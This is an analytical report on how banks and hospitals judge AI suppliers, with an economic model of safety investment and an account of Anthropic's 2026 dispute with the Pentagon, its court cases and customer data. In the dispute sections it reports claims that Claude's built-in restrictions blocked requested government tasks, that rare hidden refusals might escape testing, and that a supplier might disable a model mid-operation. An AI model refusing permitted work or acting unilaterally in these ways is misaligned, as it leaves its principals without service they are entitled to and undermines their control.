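Bank supervisors have stopped treating a bank's reputation as their concern. Goodwin's *FDIC, OCC, and Federal Reserve Announce Removal of Reputation Risk* (2026) reports that in June the three agencies deleted all references to "reputational risk" from a range of documents, including guidance on risk management and cyber security. A bank may still worry about what its customers think of its AI supplier, but it has less reason to worry about what an examiner thinks of the supplier's public image.

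Banks also follow guidance on model risk, the danger of losing money by relying on a faulty model. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced the 2011 version in April, advises banks to validate a vendor's model even when the vendor keeps the code and data secret. But a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI, and therefore most of what Anthropic and OpenAI sell, leaving banks to work out suitable controls themselves. In July, bank regulators planned to ask the industry for information on such systems, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

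Without waiting for the result, examiners have prepared to review banks' use of AI. An OCC framework (2026) for judging banks' use of what the OCC calls "Super Intelligence" has 16 components, including vendor risk, privacy, testing and operational resilience. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, now have AI questions, document requests and risk tiers from their umbrella group, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). A bank that buys a chatbot should therefore expect questions about it, even though the formal guidance on models doesn't apply.

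The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), binding on financial firms since January 2025, sets minimum terms for their contracts with technology suppliers. Each contract must state where the supplier processes data, how it protects the data and how the customer can recover it. If the service supports a critical or important function, the contract must also give the firm and its regulator unrestricted rights to inspect and audit the supplier. It must require the supplier to report developments that could seriously affect the service, and to keep the service running for a transition period after the contract ends.

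US hospitals and health insurers must comply with the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA). Before an AI supplier handles identifiable patient records for a hospital, it must sign a business associate agreement, which limits what it may do with the records and requires it to return or destroy them afterwards if feasible. The supplier must report a breach to the hospital without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it. It must also open its relevant records to the federal health department, but HIPAA doesn't give the hospital a right to audit. A hospital can't lawfully send patient records to a supplier that won't sign, whatever safety commitments the supplier has made.

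### How much of this does a public safety stance supply?

The table compares the main items of evidence with what a buyer learns from a published safety policy or a public refusal like Anthropic's.

| Evidence | What the buyer looks for | What a public safety stance supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Audit rights | Independent audit reports and a right to inspect | Nothing |
| Incident notice | A deadline for reporting breaches and a duty to fix them | Nothing |
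| Data handling | Limits on use, and return or destruction at the end | Nothing, unless the policy covers customers' data |
| Exit plan | Time and help to move to another supplier at a bearable cost | Nothing |
| Continuity | Tested plans for outages | Nothing |
| Finances | Audited accounts and pending lawsuits | Nothing reassuring, and a dispute with the government may raise questions |
| Risk management | Clear responsibilities, internal controls and independent tests | Some evidence, if the company publishes its rules and follows them |
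| Accuracy of public claims | A match between marketing and conduct | Some evidence, because others can compare the promise with what the company did |

A supplier's public stance on safety provides little of what a compliance department has to file. It helps mainly with risk management and the accuracy of claims, where the buyer has to judge the supplier's overall behaviour. It might also affect how much the buyer trusts the supplier's other answers, since a contract term is worth more if the supplier is likely to honour it.

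The items that a safety stance doesn't supply are mostly contract terms, which rivals can also offer. A supplier can keep charging extra for them only if rivals find them expensive to match. For example, a supplier with well-organised records can let customers audit it cheaply, while one with poor controls may have to rebuild its systems first. When costs differ in this way, the audit right also works as a costly signal.

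### A model of who pays for safety

A supplier has to spend money on the model itself to reduce accidents, because good paperwork alone doesn't reduce them. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) works out how much a profit-seeking supplier would spend. The paper's example is competing travel agencies whose chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about cancellations, but the same reasoning applies to banks.

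The supplier first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each bank then negotiates a fee with the supplier, decides how much safety work of its own to add, and finally competes with the other banks for customers. Only the banks face fines or lose reputation when accidents happen. The supplier cares about safety because it can charge more for a safer model.

With the supplier's data renamed s, a bank's cost of producing one unit of its service is

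c = a + b / n^β, where n = k + s^ρ.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, including the cost of accidents that training cannot prevent. The effective amount of safety training data is n, and b is the avoidable accident cost per unit when n is 1. The exponent β determines how quickly that avoidable cost falls as n grows. Tsoy takes the formula's shape from scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models' errors shrink as developers add training data.

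With b = 0.1 and β = 0.5, the accident cost per unit is 0.1 divided by the square root of n. Raising n from 100 to 400 cuts the cost from 0.01 to 0.005. Halving it again would require raising n to 1,600.

The data consist of k examples from the bank's own work and s general examples from the supplier. The supplier's examples suit the bank's tasks less well, so they count as only s^ρ of the bank's, with ρ between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, the supplier needs 160,000 examples to match 400 from the bank. But the supplier's examples improve the model for every customer.

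### What the supplier can charge

Suppose a bank will handle 16 million customer enquiries over the life of a contract, and the costs above are in dollars per enquiry. Raising n from 100 to 400 then cuts the bank's accident costs from $160,000 to $80,000. Suppose also that the model saves the bank 10 cents per enquiry, or $1.6 million in all, after subtracting the supplier's running costs but not the accident costs.

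In Tsoy's model, the supplier and the buyer split the joint gain according to their bargaining power. Suppose they split it equally. If n is 100, the gain is $1.44 million and the supplier earns $720,000 above its running costs. If n is 400, the gain is $1.52 million and the supplier earns $760,000. Halving the bank's accident costs therefore earns the supplier a governance premium of $40,000, or about 5.6% of its earlier margin. The premium is small because in this example the bank gains far more from using AI at all than from using a safer version.

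The premium shrinks further if the bank can do the safety work itself. Suppose each example from its own files costs $100 to prepare. If the supplier provides 100 examples, the bank will add 300 more for $30,000, because they reduce its accident costs by $80,000. It will stop at 400, where one more example would save less than it costs. A supplier that provides 400 from the start therefore saves the bank only the $30,000 of preparation, and the supplier's half of that is $15,000.

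A safer supplier doesn't make the bank's customers any safer unless it goes past the level of safety the bank would have reached alone. If that level is 400 and the supplier provides 250, the bank adds 150 and the total is still 400. A hospital or bank that pays more for a careful supplier may therefore be paying to do less of the work itself, with no change in the number of accidents.

Competition among suppliers limits the fee even more. If a rival offered an equally capable model at cost with an n of 100, and switching were free, the bank could switch and add its own 300 examples. The safer supplier could then charge at most $30,000 above its running costs, well below $760,000. Tsoy's main model has a single supplier, but an appendix sketches the case of several. If customers can switch freely, suppliers with equivalent models undercut one another until none earns anything from serving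 customers. If switching is difficult, fees fall but safety investment stays the same as with one supplier.

That last result depends on the appendix's assumption that each bank is first matched with a supplier, so a supplier can't win more customers by being safer. Most of the commercial claims about Anthropic are about winning customers, so the model can't test them.

### Why the supplier does too little

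Some safety work requires access to the model's training, so only the supplier can do it. Suppose there are ten banks like the one in the example, which don't compete with each other and can't raise n themselves. If the supplier raises n from 100 to 400, the banks save $800,000 in total, and the supplier collects half of that. If the work costs $600,000, the supplier won't do it because it would lose $200,000, even though the banks and the supplier together would be $200,000 better off.

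The banks would gladly pay more for a safer model, but the supplier has to spend the money before it negotiates with each bank separately. By then the safer model exists, so no bank has a reason to reimburse the supplier, and each would prefer the others to pay. Tsoy calls this a collective-action problem. The banks might avoid it by agreeing in advance to share the cost. The 2023 guidance similarly suggests that banks may gain by negotiating contracts as a group.

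A supplier with more customers can also recover the cost of safety work more easily. With 16 such banks, its half of the savings would be $640,000, enough to cover the work. The biggest AI companies therefore have a stronger financial reason to invest in safety than small ones do, regardless of their views on it.

When the banks can add examples themselves, the supplier still collects less data than would maximise the industry's joint profit, only a quarter as much if ρ is 0.5 and the gain is split equally. The banks make up the difference, so the number of accidents doesn't change, but ten banks each prepare material that the supplier could have prepared once.

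A fee per token makes each extra enquiry more expensive, so the bank uses the AI model less. A fixed subscription avoids this, and in Tsoy's model it also earns the supplier more and leads the supplier to invest more in safety.

### Competition among the buyers

Banks that compete with one another spend more on safety than they would if they coordinated. A bank with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals. It counts those customers as a gain, although the industry as a whole has gained none.

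Tsoy measures how similar competitors' products are on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With five firms, a similarity of 0.5 and a β of 0.5, the formulas imply that each firm aims for about 76% more safety data than would maximise joint profits. That is about 4% less than the best amount when customers' gains from cheaper services are also counted. With a similarity of 0.8, the firms aim for more than both amounts.

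This doesn't show that suppliers do more training than is best for the public. Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds profits to customers' gains from trade but leaves out the harm that accidents do to customers. If that harm is large and training can prevent most of it, the best level of training is higher than this measure implies.

More competition among banks can also reduce safety. Safety training costs the same whether a bank has a million customers or ten million, so when new rivals take some of its customers, each training example it prepares prevents fewer accidents. A few large banks may therefore be more willing to pay a supplier for safety than many small ones.

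### Minimum standards

A regulator could require every bank to reach a minimum level of n. In the example, where a bank chooses 400 on its own, a minimum of 300 changes nothing. A minimum of 600 forces the bank to add the equivalent of 200 examples, which cost $20,000 and prevent about $14,700 of accidents.

The rule also changes what the supplier can charge. A supplier that raises n from 400 to 600 saves the bank about $14,700 without the rule and $20,000 of compulsory work with it, so the supplier can negotiate for a share of a larger sum. A binding standard on buyers therefore gives suppliers a reason to do more, and in Tsoy's model it never makes them do less.

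An audit that requires the supplier itself to meet a minimum standard doesn't reduce total safety either, although banks may do less of their own safety work in response. Under either rule, too strict a standard can make the model unprofitable, so that banks stop using it or the supplier leaves the market. Higher fines for accidents raise safety investment by raising b, but they also reduce everyone's profits.

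In the model, moving part of the existing liability from the banks to the supplier has no effect on safety. The supplier raises its fee to cover the expected claims, and investment and profits stay the same. A bank that wins a generous indemnity from its AI supplier should therefore expect to pay for it elsewhere in the contract.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist who adapts the technology for a particular use. In the model, a weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no rule would.

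A minimum safety rule can make a product less safe if the developer relies on the rule to make the specialist do more. Suppose, with invented scores, that without a rule the developer would bring a model to a safety level of 5 and the specialist would raise it to 6. If the developer stopped at 3, the specialist would raise it only to 4, and both would lose sales. But if a rule requires the specialist to reach 5.5, the developer can stop at 3 and leave the rest to the specialist, so the product ends up at 5.5 instead of 6.

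Tsoy doesn't find this effect. In Tsoy's model, banks already make up for whatever the supplier leaves undone, up to the level they prefer, so a weak rule gives the supplier no new opportunity to cut back. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler cost formula and their lack of a direct model of competition and bargaining, though they do use bargaining solutions to decide how the two sides share revenue.

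The disagreement matters for banking because US guidance on suppliers applies to the bank, not the AI developer, and doesn't strictly bind even the bank. Tsoy's model implies that a rule that applies only to the bank does little. The other model suggests that it could do harm, particularly where the bank can't easily replace safety work that the developer has skipped.

### When the buyer can't see the safety work

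All these prices assume that the bank knows n when it negotiates. Unlike Tsoy's banks, real banks mostly don't know it, for the same reasons that governance is a hidden quality.

Suppose a bank can't raise n itself and sees only a 50% chance that its supplier raised it from 100 to 400. The expected saving falls from $80,000 to $40,000, and the supplier's half falls from $40,000 to $20,000. A supplier that skipped the work would collect the same $20,000 without the expense. Suppliers therefore underinvest even more when customers can't see the safety work, even before the two sides divide the gain.

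Audit rights and incident reports can therefore let a careful supplier charge more, as well as satisfy an examiner. Outside certification might have the same effect when the buyer is too small to run an audit. The FDIC is considering a body that would help certify banks' suppliers, according to Clark Hill's *The FDIC Looks to Establish Standards-Setting Body for Bank-Third Party Partnerships* (2026). A public refusal can replace such evidence only if it changes the bank's estimate of n, and a refusal over weapons probably changes it very little.

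Tsoy also assumes that the competing firms are alike and that AI doesn't let one of them drive the others out of business. The paper excludes catastrophic risks because its cost formula describes ordinary errors that become steadily rarer with more data. It therefore doesn't estimate what a bank would pay a supplier to help prevent a catastrophe.

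## What did refusing the Pentagon's terms cost Anthropic?

By refusing the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic directly risked an agreement worth at most $200 million over two years. The government's response put much more business at risk because it gave companies a reason to avoid Anthropic too. The refusal is strong evidence about Anthropic only if the company foresaw this larger risk.

### From agreement to blacklisting

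US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Anthropic then obtained a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and the Pentagon awarded it the two-year agreement in July 2025. The usage policy for military work was looser than the one for ordinary customers. It allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but always barred mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

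That autumn, the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two restrictions. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. They had 180 days to renegotiate, according to *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk 53 days after the order.

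Hegseth had met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on February 24 and given him until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. Otherwise, Hegseth would immediately designate the company and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on February 26.

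The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and said no military contractor, supplier or partner could do any business with the company. The formal designation, dated March 3, was narrower. Anthropic said it applied only to work on defence contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security*).

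The two sides were still negotiating on the morning of March 4, when Emil Michael, the under secretary handling the talks, emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received Hegseth's formal letter the same day and sued on March 9.

### What each side argued

Anthropic said it restricted Claude's use in lethal autonomous warfare because Claude wasn't reliable enough and a mistake could kill people. It argued for the surveillance restriction on the grounds that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. It also said that giving up the restrictions would contradict its founders' purpose in starting the company. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier.

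The Pentagon has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It mainly objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military may carry out. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, made the same point in a column quoted by Kahn (2026) in *In its fight with the Pentagon, Anthropic confronts one of the biggest crises*, saying that nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions. Rozenshtein also thought Congress should set such rules, not a defence secretary haggling with a chief executive.

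Michael said in a sworn statement that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to a restriction. Around then, he also asked Amodei what would happen if missiles were heading for the United States and Claude could help stop them. Amodei's answer outraged him, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*.

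Michael set out the case for the designation in a four-page memo. He argued that AI models are easy to manipulate and that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. He also objected that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation and that the company had used the negotiations for publicity. Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that the military can't plan properly if a critical supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

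Parts of the memo did not hold up in court. Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has installed it. The government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It then relied on the argument that it couldn't trust Anthropic not to build its own moral judgments into a model before delivery. That possibility is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic does train Claude to refuse some requests, and the Pentagon's tests might miss a refusal that appears only in rare situations. But the same concern would apply to any developer the Pentagon distrusted.

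AEI's account considers the Pentagon's underlying concerns "fundamentally legitimate" but finds serious failures in how it acted on them.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company brought two cases. In San Francisco, it challenged the designation made under a military procurement law, along with Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. It asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the other designation, made under a 2018 supply-chain security law.

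Lin suspended the measures before her on March 26 and ruled against them on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for criticising it in public, and had given the company no chance to respond first. She also found that Anthropic didn't fit the definition in the procurement law, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a military system. The government's conduct also counted against it. Hegseth had threatened to declare Claude essential to national security a few days before he called Anthropic a threat, and officials were later discussing sensitive work with the company's Mythos model. Lin added that the Pentagon may still choose whichever supplier it likes.

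The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the other designation on April 8 and upheld it two to one on September 25, with Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissenting. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion. The judges noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks government users requested. They also found that the Pentagon had acted because of a contract term it considered essential, not because of Anthropic's opinions. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes their concern that "overly constrained" models might shut down unexpectedly and cause important operations to fail.

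The courts applied different laws and disagreed about why the government had acted. Judge Lin thought the public criticism had provoked the penalties, since Anthropic had worked under the same restrictions for two years without any complaint about security. The appeals judges thought Anthropic's refusal was reason enough for the penalties.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. For now, the surviving designation keeps Claude out of the military's systems and out of contractors' work for the military, while Lin's ruling blocks the wider ban and the boycott. The ruling doesn't guarantee Anthropic any civilian government business, given the June directive against AI companies that restrict government use.

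### What Anthropic's executives swore

To win emergency relief, Anthropic had to show it would suffer harm that a later victory couldn't repair. Three executives described the damage in sworn statements, and The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, lists their main claims.

Anthropic's chief commercial officer, Paul Smith, wrote that more than 100 enterprise customers had contacted the company with "deep fear, confusion and doubt" about associating with it. One financial-services customer paused a $15 million deal. A financial technology company cut a $10 million contract to $5 million and blamed the "situation" with the Pentagon. A partner replaced Claude with a rival's model in a project for the Food and Drug Administration, which cost Anthropic more than $100 million in expected future business.

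Two financial firms also refused to sign deals worth about $80 million in total unless they could cancel at will. Inside Telecom's *Pentagon Wants Claude to Pay a Price for Saying No* mentions these deals and adds that a large grocery chain cancelled meetings. Lawyers at a Fortune 20 company with government contracts were "freaked out" about its relationship with Anthropic.

A different figure for the paused deal appeared the day after Anthropic sued. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Tells Judge Billions at Stake If US Shuns AI Tool* reports that Michael Mongan, a lawyer for the company, told Lin that a financial-services firm had paused talks on a $50 million contract. He may have been giving a higher estimate of the same deal, or he may have meant another one. Smith put the disrupted negotiations with financial institutions at about $180 million in total, and subtracting the $15 million and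 $80 million deals leaves $85 million, enough to include a $50 million deal. Unless a document settles the matter, the $15 million figure is safer to use for the paused deal because Smith gave it under oath.

Thiyagu Ramasamy, who runs Anthropic's public-sector business, expected the company to immediately lose more than $150 million in annual revenue from existing and anticipated Pentagon contracts. He wrote that if defence contractors also left, more than $500 million in expected annual public-sector revenue could shrink substantially or disappear.

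The largest estimate came from Krishna Rao, Anthropic's chief financial officer, whose statement appears in The Times of India's *Anthropic takes US government to court*. He said Anthropic stood to lose hundreds of millions of dollars in 2026 if customers took the government's actions to mean that only Pentagon work was off limits. The loss could reach "multiple billions" if many thought that any dealings with Anthropic would endanger their own government contracts.

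Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the harm look large. Its executives risked prosecution if they lied, which makes their accounts of specific events credible, but they had much more freedom in their forecasts. The disrupted bank negotiations, the lost FDA business and the reduced contract add up to about $285 million. Much of that was delayed or expected revenue, and only one cut to an existing contract had a stated amount, $5 million. The forecast harm in the billions comes from Rao's assumptions about how other customers would react.

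Lin treated the reports of worried customers as undisputed, which means only that the government didn't contest them. The D.C. Circuit gave the harm less weight, calling it a "relatively contained risk" to one private company when it refused to suspend the designation in April.

### How large was the loss for a company of this size?

The Pentagon agreement had a ceiling of $200 million over two years. If spread evenly, that would have been at most $50 million in six months, or about 0.3% of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026. The full $200 million would equal about 1.2% of that revenue.

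Anthropic was smaller when it refused the Pentagon's terms. A news report quoted by latinodev, a forum user, put its annualised revenue at $14 billion on February 12. The table compares the possible losses with that figure and with first-half revenue doubled to give a yearly rate. The table uses $2 billion for "multiple billions", the lowest amount the phrase allows.

| Possible loss | Amount | Share of $14 billion | Share of $32.6 billion |
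|---|---|---|---|
| The agreement, at its ceiling | $100 million a year | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Existing and expected Pentagon revenue | $150 million a year | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Expected public-sector revenue | $500 million a year | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Rao's broad estimate for 2026 | $2 billion | 14% | 6% |

These amounts overlap, so they can't be added together. They leave out a higher cost of raising money, which worried Rao because Anthropic had already needed more than $60 billion from outside investors. They also leave out later years. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) cites insiders who thought a lasting designation would cost Anthropic tens of billions of dollars in direct and indirect contracts.

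On the other hand, lost revenue overstates lost profit. A customer that leaves frees up computing power, and if Anthropic was as short of it as Pouladian argued, the company could sell some of it to someone else. By September, Anthropic said the designation had cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters. Outsiders can't check this without knowing which customers would otherwise have bought Claude, and how much of it.

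### Could Anthropic have foreseen the larger cost?

Anthropic knew about the threat before it refused. In mid-February a senior Pentagon official told reporters that Hegseth was close to making the designation. Slashdot's *Pentagon Threatens Anthropic Punishment* quotes the official as promising to "make sure they pay a price for forcing our hand like this." Hegseth then made the threat to Amodei in person. The day before the refusal, Kahn wrote that the designation could "eviscerate" Anthropic's growth.

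Anthropic knew about the threat but had some grounds to suspect a bluff. The government had never before designated an American company, and Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting. His two threats also contradicted each other. Katie Sweeten, a former Justice Department official, asked why the Pentagon would want to force a company to supply it if it considered that company a security risk.

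The cost of the signal therefore depends on how likely Anthropic's executives thought a lasting designation was. Suppose it would have cost $2 billion in revenue, half of which would have been profit. If the executives thought there was a 25% chance of this, the expected cost of refusing was $250 million, on top of about $50 million a year in lost profit from the agreement itself. If they thought the chance was 5%, the expected cost was $50 million, equal to one year's profit from the agreement. These probabilities are invented, and Anthropic has not published what its executives believed. But even a modest chance of designation would have made refusing much more expensive than losing the contract alone.

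Giving in could also have hurt Anthropic. According to Kahn, outside commentators had speculated that some employees would resign if the company did so. Helen Toner suggested Anthropic might also worry that future versions of Claude would learn a bad lesson from training data about the company abandoning its principles.

Anthropic doesn't hold out against every large threat, though. Kahn recalls that in 2025 it settled for $1.5 billion when it faced possible damages of tens of billions of dollars for training Claude on pirated books. That dispute concerned past conduct rather than a published safety rule, but it shows that the company will pay to remove a danger to its survival. Its willingness to risk the designation is therefore better evidence of commitment to these two restrictions than of general stubbornness.

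Once Trump and Hegseth had acted, Anthropic knew they were serious. Michael's email of March 4 suggests that a deal was still possible, so Anthropic probably did lose something real by continuing to insist on the restrictions in that first week. The later months are harder to interpret. *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation on June 3. By then the Pentagon was arguing that it couldn't trust the company whatever the contract allowed. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have escaped the penalties simply by accepting the terms on February 27. If she is right, holding out in those later months is weak evidence of Anthropic's commitment to the restrictions. Its decision on February 26 is better evidence, because Hegseth was still offering a way to avoid the designation then.

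### Were customers reacting to the refusal or to the label?

The sworn statements mostly describe customers' fear of the government. Anthropic's restrictions on military use had existed for two years, and newspapers had covered the dispute since January, but the executives tied the cancellations and pauses to what the government did from February 27 on. Rao wrote that the Pentagon had contacted several companies about their use of Claude and that law firms were advising contractors to reconsider their ties to Anthropic. His estimates also rise with the number of customers who thought the ban applied to them, and whether the ban applied wouldn't matter to a customer who simply disliked the refusal.

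Smith wrote that companies with no military ties were backing away too, and their reactions are harder to classify. They may have feared that the government would punish them next, or that Anthropic would run short of money. Some may have concluded that a company willing to defy the Pentagon was a risky supplier. The two firms that wanted the right to cancel at will could have had any of these reasons, since such a clause protects a customer whatever goes wrong.

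The refusal and the label also aren't entirely separate, because the refusal led to the label. A bank that needs uninterrupted service could reasonably avoid a supplier that has disputes with its own government, even if the bank thinks the supplier was right. But the bank would then be trying to avoid political trouble, and we would learn little from its decision about how it values safety rules.

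A researcher could partly separate the two reactions by comparing customers with and without federal contracts. If 10% of those with contracts and 4% of those without had cut their spending after February 27, the extra six percentage points would probably be due to the label. The other four points could reflect some dislike of the refusal, general anxiety, and cuts that would have happened anyway. A researcher could also check whether customers returned after Lin's March injunction suspended the wider ban, since those who had paused only because of the ban then had less reason to stay away. Anthropic has the sales records for both comparisons but hasn't published them.

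The label could also hide a commercial benefit of the refusal. A bank with federal contracts might trust Anthropic more after February 26 and still pause its purchases on its lawyers' advice. The executives were trying to prove harm, so they had no reason to tell a judge about any customers the refusal had won.

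## Did customers reward the refusal?

In the month after it refused the Pentagon's terms, Anthropic gained business customers faster than in any previous month on record. But its growth had already been accelerating since the previous autumn, and the best public data come mostly from technology-minded firms that differ from the average bank or hospital. The refusal probably won Anthropic some customers, though the data don't show how many or whether any were regulated buyers.

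### The weekend after the ban

On Saturday, February 28, the day after President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Claude became the most downloaded app in the United States. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* ranks ChatGPT second. An Instagram account called quitGPT gained about 10,000 followers, by its operator's count, and a Reddit post urging people to delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes.

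Commentators most often quote a 295% jump in US uninstalls of ChatGPT that Saturday, which TechCrunch reported from Sensor Tower's estimates of app use. Uninstalls were almost four times Friday's level. A one-day percentage change isn't enough to work out how many people left or how long they stayed away. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users by March, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026), which also describes Claude's lead in the App Store as temporary.

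Most of these people were choosing an app for themselves. They could switch in a minute and had no regulator to answer to, so their reaction is weak evidence of what a bank would do. It does show that the dispute reached a large audience, including people who recommend software at work.

### What the Ramp AI Index counts

Ramp provides companies with corporate cards and software for paying bills, so it can see which of its customers pay AI companies. Its AI Index gives the share of businesses that paid each AI company at least once in a given month, by card, invoice or bank transfer. Ramp identifies these payments from merchants' names and the items on receipts and bills. Its sample now covers more than 85,000 US businesses, according to Ramp (2026).

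Payments are better evidence of adoption than survey answers about whether a company "uses AI". But the index counts every business once, so a law office with two subscriptions counts as much as an insurer that spends millions. As Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*, a payment also doesn't establish that anyone uses the product.

The index also leaves out free tools and AI features inside other software, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. It may also miss purchases through Amazon's or Google's cloud, because the customer pays the cloud company and Ramp can credit Anthropic only if the bill mentions Claude. This gap could be large, since almost half of Anthropic's revenue comes through cloud marketplaces.

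Ramp's customers aren't typical American businesses either. When it launched the index, Ramp (2025) accepted as "a fair criticism" that its customers were more likely to adopt AI anyway. Benaich compares Ramp's figure of 55.9% of businesses paying for AI in September with the Census Bureau's 19.8% in the spring. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is too wide to treat Ramp's customers as representative of the economy.

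An OpenAI spokesperson objected in *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption*, an Axios article, that the company's large corporate deals "are not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". The objection isn't quite right about the method, because Ramp also counts invoices. But Ramp's index excludes large companies that manage their spending with another provider, such as American Express, according to Kitson (2026) in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*. Many of the biggest banks and hospital groups are probably missing for this reason.

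### Seven months of growth

The table shows the share of businesses on Ramp that paid each company. The figures come from Ramp's monthly posts, from *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic* (2025) to *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* (2026). November's shares are calculated from the changes Ramp reported for December.

| Month | Anthropic | Anthropic's gain in points | OpenAI |
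|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 14.3% | 2.1 | 35.8% |
| November | 15.1% | 0.8 | 34.8% |
| December | 16.7% | 1.6 | 36.8% |
| January 2026 | 19.5% | 2.8 | 35.9% |
| February | 24.4% | 4.9 | 34–35% |
| March | 30.6% | 6.3 | 35.2% |
| April | 34.4% | 3.8 | 32.3% |

Anthropic gained 10.1 points from October to February, or about 2.5 a month. It then gained about 6 points in March and 4 in April. Chance variation in the sample can't explain a jump of that size, because the sample at the time was roughly 50,000 firms, which gives a margin of error of less than half a point.

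February's gain of 4.9 points was the largest that Ramp had recorded, but Amodei didn't publicly refuse until February 26. Most of that month's new customers must have signed up before they could know how Anthropic would respond to Hegseth's ultimatum. Newspapers had covered the dispute since January, so it may have attracted a few customers earlier. The refusal itself may not fully explain why growth appears to have roughly doubled after it.

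The size of any effect depends on how fast Anthropic would have grown without the refusal. The next table projects April's share from February's 24.4% under four assumptions.

| Assumed growth after February | Projected share in April | Actual share minus projection |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 points a month, the average from October to January | 27.8% | +6.6 points |
| 2.5 points a month, the average from October to February | 29.4% | +5.0 points |
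| 4.9 points a month, as in February | 34.2% | +0.2 points |
| Each monthly gain 1.75 times the last, as in January and February | 48.0% | –13.6 points |

The last assumption is unrealistic, since a supplier runs out of willing customers. The first two are also questionable, because they imply that growth would have fallen back to half its February rate or less without the refusal. If growth would have continued at February's pace anyway, the refusal added almost nothing by the end of April, though it might have brought some purchases forward from April to March.

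OpenAI's share hardly moved in March, when it should have dropped if businesses were punishing the company for its Pentagon deal. It fell by 1.5 points in February, which was almost over when OpenAI made the deal, and by 2.9 points in April. Part of April's drop may have come from customers who waited for a monthly or yearly subscription to run out.

### A new method and a slower summer

In June, Ramp changed its method to capture more of what larger companies pay OpenAI and Anthropic, so the later figures can't be added to the first table. Ramp Economics Lab's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) reports that in May Anthropic rose 2.5 points to 41.0% and OpenAI fell 0.1 points to 39.5%.

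Subtracting those changes gives April figures of 38.5% for Anthropic and 39.6% for OpenAI. Under the new method, OpenAI was apparently still ahead in April, the month in which Anthropic had overtaken it under the old one, but the post describes Anthropic as "remaining the leader". Anthropic grew in the spring under either method, but the month in which it took the lead is uncertain.

The table continues the series under the new method. June's shares come from Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), July's from 方's Chinese-language *Anthropic 領跑美國企業 AI 應用市場 佔比逾四成* (2026), and October's from Kharazian's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026).

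| Month in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| April (implied) | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| May | 41.0% | 39.5% |
| June | 42.4% | 39.5% |
| July | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| August | 43.5% | 39.5% |
| September | 43.8% | 40.6% |
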